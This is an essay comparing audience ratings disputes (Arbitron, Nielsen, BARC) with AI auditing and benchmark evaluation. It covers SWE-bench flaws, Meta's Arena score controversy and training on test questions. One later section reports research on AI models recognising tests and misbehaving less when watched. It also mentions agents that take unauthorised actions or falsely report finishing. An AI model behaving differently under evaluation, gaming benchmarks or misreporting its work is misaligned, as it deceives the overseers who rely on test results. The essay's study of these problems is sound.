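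### Grading the assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different solution to the problem of speed. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, previously worked at OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Several co-authors could gain from wider auditing because they work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

Brundage and his co-authors propose that auditors inspect slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor faster changes. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. They wouldn't need to investigate the whole company again every two months, though someone would still have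 to decide which changes were large enough to matter.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far the auditor had to trust the company:

- AAL-1 represents the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
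- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Such labels would have helped readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic notice that METR relied on the company's own scores for unreleased models. But the levels mainly describe access and trust. An auditor could rule out deception by the company and still use a test that missed most dangerous tendencies, so auditors would also need to report how well their methods had been validated.

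The two designs differ in what they evaluate. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm through theft or internal use even if the company never releases it. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular system in a particular use. They think attention to frontier companies and catastrophes has drawn effort away from more common harms. The right choice depends on the risk. Inspecting OpenAI's offices would reveal little about whether a hiring tool built on its model rejects disabled applicants, and studying the hiring tool would reveal nothing about whether OpenAI's unreleased models are secure.

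The two proposals mostly agree on conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who own shares in the company under review, or whose close relatives do. They would also forbid IVOs to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients.

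Cooling-off periods make it harder to find evaluators in such a small field. If an evaluator needs ten specialists and a third of the qualified candidates have recently worked for the developer, a one-year ban on hiring them forces it to recruit from the other two-thirds. A ban on joining the developer afterward might deter some people from becoming evaluators at all. California's compromise restricts recruitment from the company but not later employment there, which leaves the greater temptation in place because the company can still reward a lenient report with a job.

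Brundage and his co-authors would put an "auditor of auditors" in charge of these rules. They envision a nonprofit like the PCAOB, the American board that oversees financial auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. One body could act faster than the many that Kalkar and colleagues propose, but a mistake in its standards would affect every auditor.

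### Could licensing make evaluation worse?

Licensing can protect established evaluators from competition. American regulators began designating credit rating agencies in 1975 and used the designated agencies' grades in rules on what banks and funds could hold. By the early 2000s, mergers had left only three designated agencies. Many investors had to consider their grades even if they did not trust them. Designation also did not prevent the inflated mortgage ratings that came before the 2008 crisis.

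Connecticut's limit of five IVOs could have a similar effect if the pilot became permanent. In California, a large accounting firm already has the staff and procedures to comply with AB 1405, while a university laboratory would have to create them. Kalkar and colleagues would require less paperwork from small IVOs, let them form consortia and offer grants to new ones. These measures would help, but the simplest protection is to require a licence only for compulsory audits, so that unlicensed researchers can keep testing AI systems and publishing their criticisms.

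BSA thinks it is too early for California to create its own framework for IVOs. Its members include companies that IVOs might assess, but the worry is reasonable. If an agency approves a test for deception in 2028 and models learn to recognise it in 2029, evaluators may keep using it because trying a better test is risky, while following the rules protects them from blame if they find nothing.

Evaluators may learn which methods work only by using them, so waiting for mature methods could delay progress. Kalkar and colleagues would have an agency first designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) based on what it can already check, such as expertise and record-keeping, and require validated methods only as they become available. An IVO would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question, and could run tests outside its plan if it reported them separately. SB 813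 partly follows this approach by requiring regular reviews of the criteria. An agency would still need staff who can recognise when a test isn't working, and such people are scarce.

The hardest objection to answer is that a licensed evaluator can give a developer credibility it hasn't earned. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom in which 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. California requires its agency to state that publishing criteria for IVOs is not an endorsement of any AI system, but many people who see a state-approved evaluator's name will never read that statement.

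Approval could also save a developer money in court. Suppose a developer faces a $200 million claim and has a 40 per cent chance of losing. If evidence from an IVO cuts that chance to 35 per cent, it reduces the developer's expected loss by $10 million, which could well be more than the evaluation cost. Under a voluntary system, the developer can also choose the IVO most likely to provide such evidence.

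Connecticut admits evidence of verification only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the risks the IVO covered. A developer can't use it against the state's attorney general, and loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction. These conditions deal well with a dishonest developer, but they do less about an honest evaluation that used a weak test. A court could ask the IVO how often its test detects a fault that is present, and give a clean result little weight if the IVO doesn't know.

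## Changing the method of measurement

An AI evaluator should replace a test it finds to be weak, just as a ratings company should correct a bias it finds in its panel. Either change moves money between competitors, even though viewing habits and the AI models have stayed the same. The competitors who lose money will attack the new method whether or not it is better. Their motive is a reason to check their claims, but they can still be right. Radio stations that lost money because of a new meter after 2007 had identified real faults in it. The television networks that blamed one of Nielsen's computer models in 2024 also seem to have identified real faults.

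### The Portable People Meter

For decades, American radio ratings came from paper diaries. Arbitron, called the American Research Bureau at the time of Harris's investigation, asked a sample of listeners to keep a diary for a week and mail it back. Some people filled in the whole week from memory at the end.

In 2007 Arbitron began replacing the diaries with the Portable People Meter, a device that looks like a pager. Stations add a code to their broadcasts that people can't hear, and the meter logs the code whenever the sound reaches it. The wearer only has to remember to carry it. Because the meter also logs stations that somebody else chose, such as in a shop, it records what people were exposed to rather than what they believed they had listened to, as the diary did.

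By December 2009 Arbitron was selling meter ratings in 33 markets, and many stations with black and Hispanic audiences were in trouble. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held a hearing that month, and its record, *Will Arbitron's Personal People Meter Silence Minority Owned Radio Stations?* (2010), contains most of the disputed figures. The chairman, Edolphus Towns, said that ratings for stations owned by or aimed at minorities had fallen by as much as 70 per cent. KLVE, a Los Angeles station owned by the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision, lost 54 per cent of its rating between the first quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009. One New York station fell from first place to fifteenth.

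Arbitron's chief executive, Michael Skarzynski, said the diaries had been wrong. He showed the committee the records of one man who had written down two stations and eight hours of listening a day. Meter data showed that such a listener also heard four or five other stations and did not listen for eight hours. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for Washington, DC, replied that one man could be chosen to prove anything, and asked for a sample.

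Skarzynski's better evidence was that ratings for Sean Hannity, a conservative talk-show host, fell 60 per cent when the meter arrived. Hannity's fans were loyal too, and a loyal listener may write down a favourite station for a whole morning after hearing half an hour of it. Some analysts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Arbitron settles bias suits on new rating system* (2009) thought people exaggerated their listening most for stations that shared their cultural identity.

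The stations' main complaint was about who carried the meters. Arbitron found most of its panellists by calling landline telephones. Ceril Shagrin of Univision, who had spent 27 years at Nielsen, testified that 25 per cent of Hispanic people and about 21 per cent of African Americans lived in homes with only mobile phones. Arbitron recruited these homes separately and limited them to between 10 and 15 per cent of each panel. Weighting can correct for having too few Hispanic panellists, but the ones recruited would still come disproportionately from homes with landlines.

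Shagrin also said that each black panellist in Atlanta represented 10,000 people. A station with 50,000 black listeners would then have about five panellists, and chance alone would typically move its estimate by more than 40 per cent. But small samples raise some stations' ratings and lower others', so they explain erratic ratings better than they explain a general fall.

Many panellists also left the meter at home. George Ivie of the MRC showed that Arbitron had no usable data from about 35 per cent of its Austin panellists aged 18 to 34 on an average day in September 2009. Compliance was worse among young African Americans in almost every market. It rose in New York after Arbitron gave panellists more in-person help.

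### How much of the fall was error

Suppose the diaries overstated a station's audience by a fraction *e*, the meter understated it by a fraction *u*, and real listening stayed the same. The new rating divided by the old one is then

(1 − *u*)/(1 + *e*)

For KLVE this ratio was 0.46. If the diaries were accurate, the meter was missing 54 per cent of the audience, but if they reported twice the actual audience, it was missing only 8 per cent. The fall in the rating is equally consistent with either explanation.

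David Honig, who led a civil rights group for minority broadcasters, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that ratings had collapsed only in markets where advertising had come to be bought and sold on the meter's figures. That is good evidence that the change of method caused the collapse, but ratings would also have fallen only in those markets if the diaries had overstated listening for years and the meter was correcting the error.

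Arbitron could have tested the two explanations by recruiting a second Los Angeles panel the way it had in Houston, from a list of addresses and with visits in person, and giving it the same meters. The MRC had accredited the Houston ratings and those of only one other market, Riverside in California. If KLVE's rating had stayed low with the second panel, the error was probably in the diaries, and if it had recovered, the error was probably in the use of landlines. The evidence for each error is fairly strong, so both were probably present.

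The MRC's voluntary code recommends that a company wait for accreditation before it launches a new service, and keep an accredited service running until its replacement is accredited. Arbitron did neither in most markets. Skarzynski pointed out that the code requires only an audit before launch and that accreditation can take many years. Shagrin wanted the diaries to continue alongside the meter, which would have suited her employer, Univision, whose diary ratings were higher. But she also had an argument unrelated to Univision's interests, which was that Arbitron had 31 panels to repair because it expanded after customers reported the faults in the first markets.

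### What the lawsuits changed

New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, sued Arbitron in October 2008 and asked a judge to block the meter in the New York area. New Jersey's attorney general filed a similar suit, and both states settled in January 2009. According to Radio World's *Arbitron, Two States Settle PPM Disputes*, Arbitron paid New York $260,000, including costs, and New Jersey about $130,000. It gave another $100,000 to the National Association of Black Owned Broadcasters for a project to support minority radio.

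These were small sums for a company that earned more than $400 million a year, so the promised changes in method mattered more. In a statement carried by HispanicAd, Arbitron denied wrongdoing but agreed to recruit partly by address, starting with 15 per cent of its New York recruitment. RBR's *Arbitron settles New York & New Jersey lawsuits over PPM* quotes Cuomo as saying the meter "should not have been released in its current form", but the settlement let Arbitron keep selling the ratings while it improved them.

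California and two of its cities sued Arbitron over the same complaint about recruitment. Arbitron paid $400,000 to settle and agreed to change its methods by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Arbitron to Pay $400,000 in Lawsuit over Ratings* (2012). This settlement came more than three years after the first ones, when the meter had long been the standard audience measure in most large American cities.

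### Adding device data to Nielsen's panel

Nielsen's newer method for television combines three sources of data, each of which misses something. The panel identifies the people watching, but few of its members watch any given small channel. Set-top boxes report what a household tunes to, but not what it watches through an aerial or an app on the television itself. Smart televisions can recognise a picture whether it comes from a set-top box, an aerial or an app, but the data come only from certain brands, and the companies that supply them don't recognise every channel covered by Nielsen's panel.

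To combine the sources, Nielsen first groups the devices into households. A machine-learning model then predicts the age and sex of the people in each household, and further modelling estimates who was watching. Finally, Nielsen weights the panel and the device homes so that together they match the country. A mistake in any step affects the ratings.

Nielsen adopted the combined method for all its national ratings in September 2025. The NFL then reported an average of 18.7 million viewers a game for the season, up from 17.5 million a year earlier, with some of the increase due to the new method. Nielsen had also extended its count of viewing outside the home, so the gain can't be attributed to device data alone. Univision had done badly under the radio meter, but this time its prime-time television audience rose 3 per cent, as did that of its rival Telemundo. MediaPost attributed the increases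 partly to better measurement of Spanish-language homes.

Networks that sell audiences aged 25 to 54 lost out. Their trade body, the VAB, compared the new ratings with panel-only ratings for 33 networks over four weeks, according to AdExchanger. Its president, Sean Cunningham, told The Current that the new method over- or under-reported by roughly 20 per cent. That gap is an error in the new method only if the panel ratings are correct, and for a small network they may not be. Suppose 40,000 panellists are aged 25 to 54 and 0.1 per cent of them watch a channel. The panel rating then rests on about 40 people and has a standard error of 16 per cent, so a gap of 20 per cent could easily come from sampling error in the panel.

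The networks' complaint about the demographic model was stronger. Suppose a programme has a million viewers, 400,000 of them aged 25 to 54, and the model wrongly classifies one in ten of that group as older. The total audience is still a million, but the network can charge advertisers for only 360,000 viewers in the age group they want.

According to Cunningham, network researchers told Nielsen in June 2024 that they suspected this model. AdExchanger reported that Nielsen told clients in July that the model was not driving the differences they had noticed. Two years later, Nielsen announced a correction to the same model so it would "not artificially skew toward older residents". Nielsen hasn't said how large the skew was, so it may explain only a little of the networks' losses. But the networks had suspected a model that did need correcting, and Nielsen had initially told them to look elsewhere.

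### One month with two results

Nielsen also publishes The Gauge, a monthly report on how Americans divide their television time. Advertisers don't base deals on it, but streaming companies and networks often quote it. In February 2026 Nielsen replaced estimates from its own panel with estimates from DASH, the independent survey of television equipment that the MRC had asked for.

*Delayed Nielsen Data Will Show Traditional TV Back on Top (for Now)* (Coffee, 2026) attributes the unpublished February figures to people with direct knowledge of them. The January figures come from Nielsen's previous report.

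| Month and method | Streaming | Broadcast and cable |
|---|---|---|
| January, old method | 47.0% | 42.7% |
| February, new method | 41.9% | 47.4% |

A comparison of the two months would have shown streaming losing about 5 points. The Super Bowl and the Winter Olympics favoured broadcast television in February. But Nielsen later published the February figures under the old method instead, and they showed little change, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen February Gauge Report Shows Little Change*. Most of the apparent loss therefore probably came from the new method.

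An estimate of household equipment can have this effect because viewing habits vary with equipment. In an invented example, all homes watch for the same amount of time, but homes with cable or an aerial spend 30 per cent of it on streaming and homes with only broadband spend 90 per cent. If the estimate is that 40 per cent of homes have only broadband, streaming's share of viewing comes to 54 per cent. If the true proportion is 30 per cent, the share is 48 per cent.

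After streaming companies asked for more information, Nielsen postponed the report by a week and then put off the new method until the autumn. TheWrap's *The Fight Over Nielsen's Gauge Measurement Changes Goes Beyond Frustrated Streamers* describes the companies as unhappy with the result rather than the method. Cunningham called the delays "indefensible manipulations". Nielsen replied that the VAB's members include its competitors, and that the ratings its clients pay for had used the survey since February.

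The streaming companies could also have fairly objected that the survey data was out of date. Nielsen said in its August announcement that the DASH estimates used survey data from 2024, and that it would now adjust them to reflect more recent behaviour. If more homes had given up cable in the meantime, the February figures probably overstated broadcast and cable somewhat. The older survey may still have been better than Nielsen's own panel for this purpose, but the true figure could well lie between the two results.

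The delay hurt the networks. In August, YouTube reached a record 15.8 per cent of American television time under the method that Nielsen had already replaced in its paid ratings. The August report was the last to use the old method, according to *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026). Nielsen promised to publish the September and October reports together later in the year, and by 25 October it had published neither.

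### Different scores for the same AI model

AI evaluators can change a model's score just as easily. For example, they can require the model to answer each question correctly several times instead of once. How much this changes the score depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

Suppose two models each answer 97 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same 3 per cent, while the second makes its mistakes at random. If the evaluator starts counting a question as correct only when the model answers it correctly five times in a row, the first model still scores 97 per cent, but the second scores about 86 per cent (0.97⁵). The second model's developer would probably object to the change.

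Prompts and tools also affect scores. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded the software around its models in February 2026. A model tested in March could therefore beat one tested in January without being better at programming. Epoch also uses only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems that it could validate on its own machines. A model that solves 400 of those scores 82.6 per cent. On the full set it could score from 80 to 83.2 per cent, depending on how many of the other 16 it solves.

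Graders make two kinds of mistake. If a grader accepts a fraction *s* of correct answers and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, a model that is right with probability *t* receives an average score of

*st* + *f*(1 − *t*)

If a grader marks 90 per cent of correct answers as correct, but also 10 per cent of wrong ones, two models that answer 80 and 70 per cent of questions correctly will score 74 and 66 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. A more accurate grader would raise both scores, and readers who didn't know the grader had changed would think the models had improved.

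### OpenAI gives up its own benchmark

OpenAI competed on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark it had produced. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the company published 500 of them in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked such tests to the company's own risk framework, which defined medium risk partly by the ability to do software engineering without help.

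In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or faulty problems were responsible. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

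Some tests depended on details that the problem never specified. In one case, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned, so a good fix that used another name would fail. Other tests covered work beyond the stated problem. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

About 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent, so the leading model, at 80.9 per cent, had little room left to improve. That limit was not strict, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by what it had seen in training. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

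OpenAI had an interest in the verdict, since any developer would like to discard a test on which its progress has slowed. Its evidence is still good, because the problems are public and anyone can read the examples. Epoch also labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it has done paid work for OpenAI.

OpenAI's choice of problems to audit is harder to defend as a basis for correcting scores. It looked only at problems its own model had trouble with, where an auditor mostly finds correct answers marked wrong. Wrong answers marked correct would be among the problems the model had passed. A developer that corrected scoring errors only on the problems its model failed would raise the model's score even if the test had as many errors in the model's favour as against it.

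When a test rejects correct solutions, customers underestimate the product, and the developer's risk staff underestimate what the model can do without supervision. The company may correct such a test quickly if the low score hurts marketing, but more slowly if it keeps the model below a risk threshold.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but admitted that it isn't perfect. Other developers were free to ignore the advice. But if some adopt a new test and others keep the old one, customers can't compare the two groups' models on either test, and each developer can stay with whichever test suits it.

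### Fairer ways to change a method

Advance notice gives customers time to renegotiate contracts and find mistakes. It works badly when customers learn who will lose before the company has committed to the change. Nielsen told clients about the DASH survey months ahead, but they saw figures only in early March. In a letter to them, Nielsen expressed regret that it had not given more warning of the effect on The Gauge. By then, clients who disliked the figures could ask for a delay. A ratings company could instead set the launch date and the standard for judging the new method before releasing the estimated effects to everyone at once. Customers could still stop a faulty method, but they would have to show that it failed the standard.

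Some delays are reasonable. The Media Rating Council accepted a postponement of Nielsen's remaining changes until 31 August because customers wanted more time and better estimates of the impact (*MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update*, 2026). But the MRC had made these changes a condition of accreditation, and the networks that the old model undercounted kept losing money all summer. A delay could include a provisional adjustment for the customers it harms, to be settled once the new figures are available.

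Before changing a test, an evaluator should announce the subject, the scoring rule and the date but keep the new questions secret, because a developer that receives them in advance can train on them.

Running the old and new methods side by side separates the effect of the method from real changes in the audience. If the new method finds 10 per cent fewer viewers across the whole market for the same programmes, buyers and sellers can raise the price per thousand by 11 per cent and leave total spending unchanged. Individual stations would still gain or lose, and those whose audiences the old method overstated ought to lose. Running two panels is expensive, and somebody has to pay for it. Each side is also tempted to quote the number that favours it, so the parties need to agree which one counts until the changeover.

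On 31 August Nielsen made seven changes at once. According to Daily Research News, it had argued that this would minimise disruption and simplify comparisons. Customers have only one break in their records to deal with, but a network whose rating falls can't tell which change was responsible, or whether one error is hiding another. Nielsen could find out by processing the same week's data seven more times, leaving out a different change each time, and could give clients the results.

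Hernan Lopez, a media consultant, asked Coffee what the new method would have shown a year earlier. Rescoring past results answers that question. Nielsen can reprocess stored data, and has promised clients some earlier figures for The Gauge. Arbitron couldn't go back and use meters to measure the people who had filled in diaries in 2006. AI evaluators are in a better position than either company because they can give an old model a new test and get a true comparison, as long as the developer still makes that model available. Developers could promise to keep retired versions accessible to evaluators for several years.

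Rescoring can also change a ranking. Suppose one model solved 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, including 10 of the 82 faulty ones, and a rival solved 395, including 2 faulty ones. On the 418 sound problems, the first model scores 93.3 per cent and the rival 94.0. A developer that has already advertised its lead won't welcome the correction, so a benchmark's owner should say in advance that it will publish corrected scores for every model and keep the old ones on record.

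Readers also need to know when a method has been revised. Epoch warned readers about its upgraded software, though a version number beside every score would be better. The MRC was less open in its May update. It said that its members would be able to follow the rest of its review of Nielsen's changes, but that it planned no further public updates unless its audits required them. An advertiser outside the MRC therefore had to rely on Nielsen's own description of the seven changes.

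Under these procedures, the owner of the measurement still judges complaints about it. Arbitron's critics went to state attorneys general because the MRC could recommend changes but not order them. An attorney general can threaten to stop sales but has no special knowledge of sampling. The MRC has that knowledge, but many of its members gain or lose from each decision.

An appeal body could combine the two if statisticians and independent experts served on it for fixed terms, and the measured parties could submit evidence but not vote. It would need the power to order a correction or a longer trial, and a deadline for its decisions so that nobody could appeal merely to delay. Complainants would have to identify a fault, not just show that their rating had fallen, and the body could then commission its own test. In the Arbitron dispute, that test could have been a second Los Angeles panel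 recruited the way Houston's was. For SWE-bench Verified, it could have been an audit of a random sample of all 500 problems, including the ones OpenAI's model had solved.

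## How measured parties game the numbers

A broadcaster or AI developer games a measurement when it improves its result without improving what the result ought to show. Gaming often breaks no rule, and some of it is hard to tell from honest effort. A measured party can interfere at four points:

- It can prepare a special version of its product for the test.
- It can influence the panel members or voters whose choices count.
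- It can alter the signal from which a ratings company or evaluator infers the result.
- It can produce several results and let only the good ones count.

A defence against one of these tactics may do nothing about the others. Doubling the size of a panel makes bribery more expensive, for example, but it doesn't stop a network from dropping its worst nights from the average.

### A special product for the test

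For decades, Nielsen measured many local American television audiences mainly during the "sweeps" months of November, February, May and July. Networks and stations saved their season finales, celebrity guests and most lurid news investigations for those months. The viewers were real, but advertisers used the results to price time in the rest of the year, when programmes were more ordinary. If a station drew 100,000 viewers during the sweeps and 80,000 in April, an advertiser who bought April time at the sweeps figure paid 25 per cent too much per viewer.

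Measuring all year removes the incentive to game the sweeps, but with paper diaries it would have cost more than three times as much, because the four sweeps covered only about 16 weeks. Electronic meters eventually made continuous measurement affordable.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a score that put it near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The score belonged to another version, which Meta had labelled experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

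That rank may make the public model look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that the score differences were often marginal, and that the same ranking put an older Qwen model above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, but neither ranks it near the top.

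Yann LeCun's later remark that Meta's results "were fudged a little bit" is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he made the remark while leaving to start his own AI company, and he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. The gap between the two versions on the same leaderboard doesn't depend on his word. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole group, so the episode may have harmed those responsible more than a high rank helped them.

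Arena has since tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will sell. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. The rule works only if somebody compares them, and a difference of two places on the leaderboard is much harder to detect than a difference of 30.

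### Training on the test

A developer can also inflate a model's score by training it on the test questions. This may happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes many benchmarks. In a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for at least some tasks.

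Arena is still open to gaming, even though its users write new questions every day, because many questions repeat earlier ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 197,000 Arena conversations and found that 7.3 per cent of the questions asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9 per cent counting close paraphrases. A developer who has collected many of one month's questions therefore already has some of those that users will ask the next month.

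To find out how much this could help, the researchers trained the same small model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, with another AI model as the judge. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the model had improved more broadly.

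| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. With 500 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gain.

The leaderboard, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human voters, so the result is no evidence about Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate almost perfectly with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that developers had not trained on Arena's questions, and it might not hold for models that score better with the AI judge than with people. The experiment shows that training on Arena's questions can produce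 a large, narrow gain, but it doesn't measure how large the gain would be among real voters.

Some of this gain may be legitimate, because people do ask those questions and a developer that learns what they want can make a better product. It becomes gaming when the model improves only on the test. Arena now limits the benefit by keeping only a few copies of its most repeated questions. This filter, strengthened in July 2025, discards about 10 per cent of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

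### Bribed homes and organised voters

The best-known accusation of panel tampering comes from India. In October 2020 BARC, the industry's ratings body, complained through the contractor Hansa Research Group that several channels were bribing panel homes, according to Madhyamam's *Relief to Arnab Goswami, Mumbai court allows withdrawal of TRP case*. Mumbai police accused Republic TV, an English-language news channel, and two smaller channels. They alleged that poor households, including people who didn't understand English, took money to leave their televisions tuned to Republic. Arnab Goswami, the channel's editor-in-chief, denied the allegations and said the police were retaliating for his channel's criticism of them.

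BARC's equipment offers little protection against a bribe of this kind. Business Standard's *Broadcasters want Barc ratings back* (2026) explains that the meter identifies a channel from an inaudible code in its sound, and household members press buttons on a remote control to show who is watching. If people took money to press their buttons and then left the room, the meter would identify the channel correctly but still count them as viewers.

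A small audience is also cheap to inflate. With about 55,000 panel homes for 210 million television households, each panel home represents about 3,800 households if all count equally. Suppose 50 panel homes normally watch an English-language news channel. Bribing ten others to tune in would raise its rating by 20 per cent, adding about 38,000 households that weren't watching.

BARC published no ratings for individual news channels from October 2020 until March 2022, so even channels that nobody had accused went without ratings for 17 months. The ban on all BARC ratings that began in July 2026 is a separate matter. Business Standard reports that it is to last until BARC's licence is renewed.

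No court decided whether the bribery had happened. Newslaundry's *2020 TRP scam case* (2024) reported that the Enforcement Directorate, a federal agency that investigates financial crime, found no evidence against Republic's channels. The state government, which had changed hands since 2020, decided to drop the case, and in March 2024 a Mumbai court allowed the police to withdraw it. According to Scroll.in, the prosecutor told the court that a conviction was unlikely and that nobody, including advertisers, the broadcasting regulator and BARC, had claimed that an offence took place.

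That is odd, because the case began with a complaint from BARC's own contractor. The prosecutor may have meant something narrower. Advertisers would have been the main victims, but they did not press the case, and each one's loss would have been small and hard to prove. BARC can punish broadcasters itself. In 2020 it fined another company, TV Today Network, 500,000 rupees (about $7,000) over viewership manipulation, and the company challenged the fine in court. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a broadcaster that could earn far more from a higher rating.

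Arena hides the names of the models until a user has voted to make the rankings harder to rig, much as a ratings company hides the addresses of the homes it measures. In 2025, researchers led by Yangsibo Huang showed that they could identify which model had written an answer more than 95 per cent of the time. In an offline simulation of the leaderboard, about a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the rankings. The researchers worked with Arena on defences, and they didn't show that any developer had bought votes.

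Since July 2025, Arena has used a stronger filter to discard votes from conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, such as by asking its name. Such votes are less than 4 per cent of the total. In September 2025 it added a filter for users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. If Arena published the exact rules for either filter, an organised group could keep its votes just within them. Because it doesn't, outsiders have to trust that it isn't also discarding votes from honest people with unusual tastes.

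### Changing the signal

The portable meters that measure American radio audiences detect a code hidden in each station's sound. The code is inaudible because louder sound covers it. A rock song provides plenty of cover, but a talk show with quiet voices and pauses provides less, so the meter may miss its listeners. In the mid-2010s, a company in the Telos Alliance, a broadcasting equipment maker, began selling stations a processor called Voltair that made the code easier to detect.

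Whether this counts as gaming depends on which listeners the meters had been missing. Suppose two talk stations each have 100,000 listeners and the meters detect 80 per cent of them. If one station buys a processor that raises detection to 95 per cent, its measured audience becomes 95,000, about 19 per cent larger than its rival's 80,000. Its figure is now closer to the truth, but the comparison is wrong because the two stations still have equal audiences. A stronger code might also reach the meters of people who can barely hear the station.

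Nielsen tested the device and declined to support it. In 2015 it introduced a stronger code for every station. This was a better remedy than a ban because it also repaired the fault that had made Voltair worth buying. Only Nielsen could do this, since it controlled both the code and the meters. The drawback was that the method changed partway through a data series. In the example, both stations would now show 95,000 listeners, and an advertiser comparing them with the previous year would see growth that hadn't happened.

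Evaluators use a model's behaviour during a test to infer how it will behave in use. That inference can fail if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. In 2025, researchers led by Joe Needham gave leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

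Recognising a test can change how a model behaves and so affect the result, though it doesn't have to. When Anthropic suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. METR and Anthropic were both still concerned about this in 2026.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of sensitive situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction *r* of tests. The evaluator will measure a rate of

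10% × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time, but recognises 80 per cent of tests as tests and behaves well in those. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then 2 per cent, a fifth of the true one. An evaluator who knew how often the model recognised tests could correct for this, but that share is hard to estimate because a model doesn't always mention that it has noticed.

A developer may have done nothing to make its model recognise tests and behave better in them, unlike a station that installs a processor. It still benefits from the favourable result, and it can make the problem worse by training on material that resembles safety tests. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, which takes more work each time models improve, or they can observe real use. Arena took the second approach in October 2026, when it used users' real sessions to rank AI agents by how often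 they take unauthorised actions or falsely report that they have finished. Real tasks contain fewer signs of a test for a model to recognise. But such a ranking reveals a fault only after users have encountered it, so it suits common failures better than catastrophic ones.

### Leaving out the bad nights

On the Friday before Memorial Day in 2017, NBC reported its evening news to Nielsen as "NBC Nitely News". Nielsen's automated system treated this as a separate programme, so the low holiday audience didn't count towards the average for *NBC Nightly News*. The misspelling appeared only in the logs that the network filed with Nielsen, according to the Washington Examiner's *NBC's Fake News Show*.

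In an invented example, a newscast draws 8 million viewers each night from Monday to Thursday and 6.5 million on Friday. It averages 7.7 million for the week, but 8 million if Friday is left out. Leaving out Friday would put it ahead of a rival that drew 7.8 million every night, even though the rival had the higher average for the full week.

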